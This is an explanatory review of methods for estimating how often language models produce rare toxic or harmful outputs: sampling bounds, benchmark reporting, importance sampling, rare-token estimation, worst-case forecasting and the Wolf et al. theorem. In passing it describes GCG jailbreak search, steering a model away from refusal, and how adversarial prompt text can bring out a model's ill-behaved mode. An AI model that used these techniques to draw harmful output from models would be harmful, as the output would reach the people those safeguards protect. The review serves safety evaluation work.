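If all 1,000 outputs sampled in a test are clean, the upper limit on the model's rate of toxic outputs is 0.3%, because a model with a higher rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time. At a million queries a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 toxic outputs a day. Ruling out a rate above one in a million to the same standard would take about three million clean outputs.

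This calculation assumes that the classifier catches every toxic output. If it catches only 69%, the limit rises to 0.43%. The calculation also assumes that the outputs are independent draws from the population that the researcher wants to describe. Ten prompts with 100 clean answers each make 1,000 outputs but only ten draws from the population of prompts. If a quarter of all prompts reliably led to abuse, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time.

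The limit therefore covers only prompts drawn in the same way as those in the test. An attacker searches for prompts that work. If one six-token string triggers abuse, a random test will practically never include it, but a gradient search may find it. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 0.00% on ToxiGen, yet GCG made it reproduce 57% of a set of harmful strings, and both results can be correct because they concern different inputs.

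### How benchmarks report uncertainty

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that few give readers enough information to make such calculations. For 79% of them, the main or only result is the share of outputs that pass or fail, usually without a confidence interval. Although 94% acknowledge uncertainty, most do so only in a disclaimer. Practical steps to reduce it mainly address the judges, for example by having several vote, and seldom address the choice of prompts or the randomness of the model. Of the benchmarks, 89% are based on fixed data sets.

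Yu and colleagues recommend calling such results observed frequencies, because the word "probability" suggests that they apply beyond the test. To get closer to the risk in use, they multiply the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are:

(1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries.

Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content in one benchmark, and such requests make up about 0.14% of the conversations in WildChat. Multiplying the 4.9% it didn't refuse by 0.14% gives about 0.00007, or 70 in a million queries. This figure is rough because an answer that isn't a refusal may not be toxic, and WildChat's users aren't typical of all users.

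Two of the paper's four examples also don't match the formula. For violence and extremism, the paper reports about 0.0115, but the formula gives 0.0015. For sexual content, it reports 0.0012 instead of 0.009. With the corrected figures, sexual content replaces violence and extremism as the most common of the four categories.

Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower limit on the risk in use, and adding a safety margin as engineers do. This is reasonable for the worst case but can be wrong for average use, since a benchmark made of provocative prompts may produce far more failures than ordinary conversation.

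### A hundred answers to each of a thousand prompts

Sampling each prompt many times can show how risk varies between prompts. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) ran the first 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts 100 times each through Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. An open classifier labelled each output as toxic or not, based on the output alone.

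Most prompts never led to toxic output, and only 0.6% of OLMo's outputs were toxic. But an unfinished sentence about Hillary Clinton led to toxic output in 19 of 100 runs on both OLMo and Llama. If every prompt had OLMo's average 0.6% chance of producing toxic output, 19 toxic outputs in 100 runs would have been practically impossible. Another prompt, about supporters of Donald Trump, led to 27 toxic outputs on Llama and three on OLMo.

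The less likely a prompt is to elicit toxic output, the more samples a test needs to detect the risk. If the risk is 19% per sample, a single sample misses it about four times out of five, while 25 samples miss it less than 1% of the time. If the risk is 3%, even 25 samples contain no toxic output 47% of the time.

The highest counts are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked them out of 1,000 prompts, and some prompts rank highest partly by chance. The paper describes both models as tuned to produce little toxic output, but it links to versions whose names lack the "Instruct" label that their developers use for instruction-tuned models, so the tested models were probably undefended. The study therefore shows how unevenly toxicity can be spread over prompts, but not how much remains after safety training.

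Goethals and colleagues also masked words in the riskiest prompts to see which words affected the output. One prompt, which mentioned the political strategist Steve Bannon and the Confederate flag, led to toxic output in 9 of 100 Llama runs. Masking either Bannon's name or the word "Under" lowered the count to zero. This suggests that the risk depended on the exact wording and not on a single offensive word, although part of the drop may be chance.

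When a language model wrote new prompts around five random words from these explanations, 3.0% of OLMo's outputs were toxic. When the words came from the riskiest prompts in general, 2.3% were. Both rates are well above 0.6%, but with 100 samples per method, the gap between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

### Ten thousand answers from safety-tuned models

Angell and colleagues took many more samples, and their models certainly had safety tuning. They gave five instruction-tuned models the 313 forbidden requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak, and collected 10,000 answers to each. They measured harmful help in general rather than toxicity.

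| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 looked equally safe after one answer, but no longer did after 10,000 answers. Olmo 3 gave a harmful answer to one request under greedy decoding, and to about 56 requests with enough sampling.

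With so many samples, even rare errors by the judge can affect the results. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63% of the requests would have at least one answer labelled harmful even if every answer were safe. Olmo's figure is lower than that, so the judge must have been more accurate on Olmo's answers. For the other models, false alarms could account for part of the increase.

### Estimating a rare risk from fewer samples

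Ten thousand answers per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. If q(x | c) is the probability that the altered model gives answer x to prompt c, p(x | c) is the original model's probability, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is

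(1/k) Σ_i h(x_i) p(x_i | c) / q(x_i | c).

Suppose the original model answers harmfully once in 1,000 tries, and the altered model makes each harmful answer 200 times as likely. In 500 tries, the altered model produces about 100 harmful answers. Each counts as 1/200 of a harmful answer, so the estimated rate for the original model is 0.5/500, or 0.001. In 500 tries, the original model would more often than not produce no harmful answers.

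The researchers make the altered model by adding a vector to its activations that shifts it away from refusal. They can also switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, which keeps the two sets of probabilities closer together. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a variant that changes the model's weights instead.

The method's estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, though it used only a tenth to a twentieth as many. It needs access to the model's weights, and it works badly if the altered model rarely produces the kind of harm the original would. Ten thousand samples are also too few to check the smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion.

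The researchers then had another language model reword each of 309 requests 25 times without trying to make them more effective. For a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated risk was about one in a million. The riskiest rewording meant practically the same thing, but its estimated risk was 19%. A low risk on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that similar prompts are also low-risk, even when nobody is attacking the model.

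### Rare outputs on random prompts

Randomness can also come from the prompts. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used greedy decoding and asked how often a random prompt would make a model produce a particular token. They tested three small models on eight kinds of prompts, such as random sequences of English words or fragments of Python code.

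To get nearly exact probabilities to compare the estimates with, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

Two of the methods use importance sampling on the prompts. ITGIS uses gradients to sample tokens that make the target output more likely, treating each position separately. MHIS moves through the space of prompts by replacing one token at a time, much as GCG does, so it can find combinations of tokens that work together.

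The other two methods don't need to find a prompt that works. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each of the model's final activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,000 prompts it gets about 4.3 billion artificial activations and counts how many would produce the target token. QLD assumes the two parts are independent. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

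The next table shows the factor by which a typical estimate was wrong, calculated from the paper's average squared errors. The first row shows the result of guessing the same probability for every token.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| GLD | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| ITGIS | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| MHIS | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

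Even the best method for each model was typically wrong by a factor of four to six. These errors include a correction that Wu and Hilton fitted using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods without this correction. ITGIS and MHIS often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate. The paper's own method reaches a rare event in stages, so a one-in-a-million event might be reached through six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. This method was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better because of its tendency to overestimate. A safety team might well prefer overestimates, since an estimate of zero looks like proof of safety.

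All these experiments concern single output tokens, and prompts whose tokens are independent of each other. In real prompts the tokens depend on each other, and a developer could block a single forbidden token. The more lasting idea is that it may be possible to estimate the probability of an output even when an attack can't find an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input with a given code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

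### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the highest risk among tens of thousands of queries from a test with at most 1,000. They first measure the probability p that each test query leads to the harmful behaviour and convert it into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line,

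log(1/n) = aψ + b,

where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst of a larger number of queries.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a risk of 0.03% and the worst in 1,000 has a risk of 1.8%. The values of −log p are then about 8 and 4. The line implies that this number halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, to 2 for 10,000 and 1 for 100,000. The corresponding risks are 14% and 37%. A developer who had seen only safe answers in the small test could therefore predict that a larger deployment would include a very risky query.

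The researchers tested this with requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, using two Claude models and their base versions. In most experiments they measured the probability of a fixed harmful text or keyword, which takes less computation than judging many sampled answers. For deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest risk. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have been very wrong. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

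The forecast assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same source, and that the pattern in the top ten scores continues. Jones and colleagues warn that ten scores can vary a lot between test sets. The first assumption would fail if an attacker learned from each answer, because the later queries would differ from the test queries.

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their own risk estimates and reported that it was reliable. But they split 7,725 reworded requests at random into test and deployment sets, so rewordings of the same request could appear in both. Forecasting the risk of entirely new requests may be harder.

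### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, if a model has any chance of producing a behaviour, some prompt can bring it out, and longer prompts can do so with higher probability. If those assumptions hold, training that makes abusive output rarer without eliminating it leaves the model open to attack.

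The proof treats the model as a mixture of two writers, one ill-behaved and one not:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P₋ is the ill-behaved part, and α is its weight before any prompt. A prompt s changes the weights in the way that evidence changes a belief. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the ill-behaved part become

[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)].

The attacker therefore wants text that P₋ would be much more likely to write than P₊. If each such sentence raises the logarithm of the odds by β on average, the number of sentences needed to bring the weight of P₋ to 1 − ε is roughly

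[log(1/α) + log(1/ε)] / β.

With α at one in a million, β = 1 and a desired weight of 99%, the attacker needs 19 sentences. If further training reduced α to one in a billion, the attacker would need only seven more. On this account, a very low rate of toxic output in ordinary use gives little protection against a determined attacker.

The short version of the theorem, that any positive probability is enough, leaves out two assumptions. P₋ must keep behaving badly after every prompt, and further text must keep distinguishing it from P₊. A model could, for example, add an insult to one sentence in a million, whatever the prompt. The insult has a positive probability, but no prompt can raise it, because the model has no ill-behaved part for a prompt to bring out.

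Real models do respond to prompts, and undefended ones tend to continue abuse with more abuse, so the assumptions are more plausible for them. The assumptions are less obvious for a chatbot. A user can send a hostile message to a polite assistant just as easily as to a rude one, so the message may be weak evidence of which kind will answer. The assistant's own earlier messages would be better evidence, but the chat format normally prevents a user from writing those. Training can also teach a model to answer abuse politely, which would lower β as well as α.

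Another reply is that a chatbot accepts a limited amount of text. The limit matters if β is tiny, since β = 0.001 would require more than 18,000 sentences in the example above, but not if 19 sentences are enough. A developer can also add an output filter, which the theorem doesn't cover because it concerns only the language model. The filter can block abuse whatever the prompt, but only if it recognises the abuse.

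The theorem also doesn't give a method for finding the prompt. The proof samples it from P₋, which nobody has as a separate model. An attacker could fine-tune an open model to be abusive and use its text instead, but that text might not work on the target. GCG's success against safety-tuned models fits the theorem's conclusion but doesn't confirm its explanation, because GCG searches for any tokens that make the target string likely and doesn't rely on P₋.
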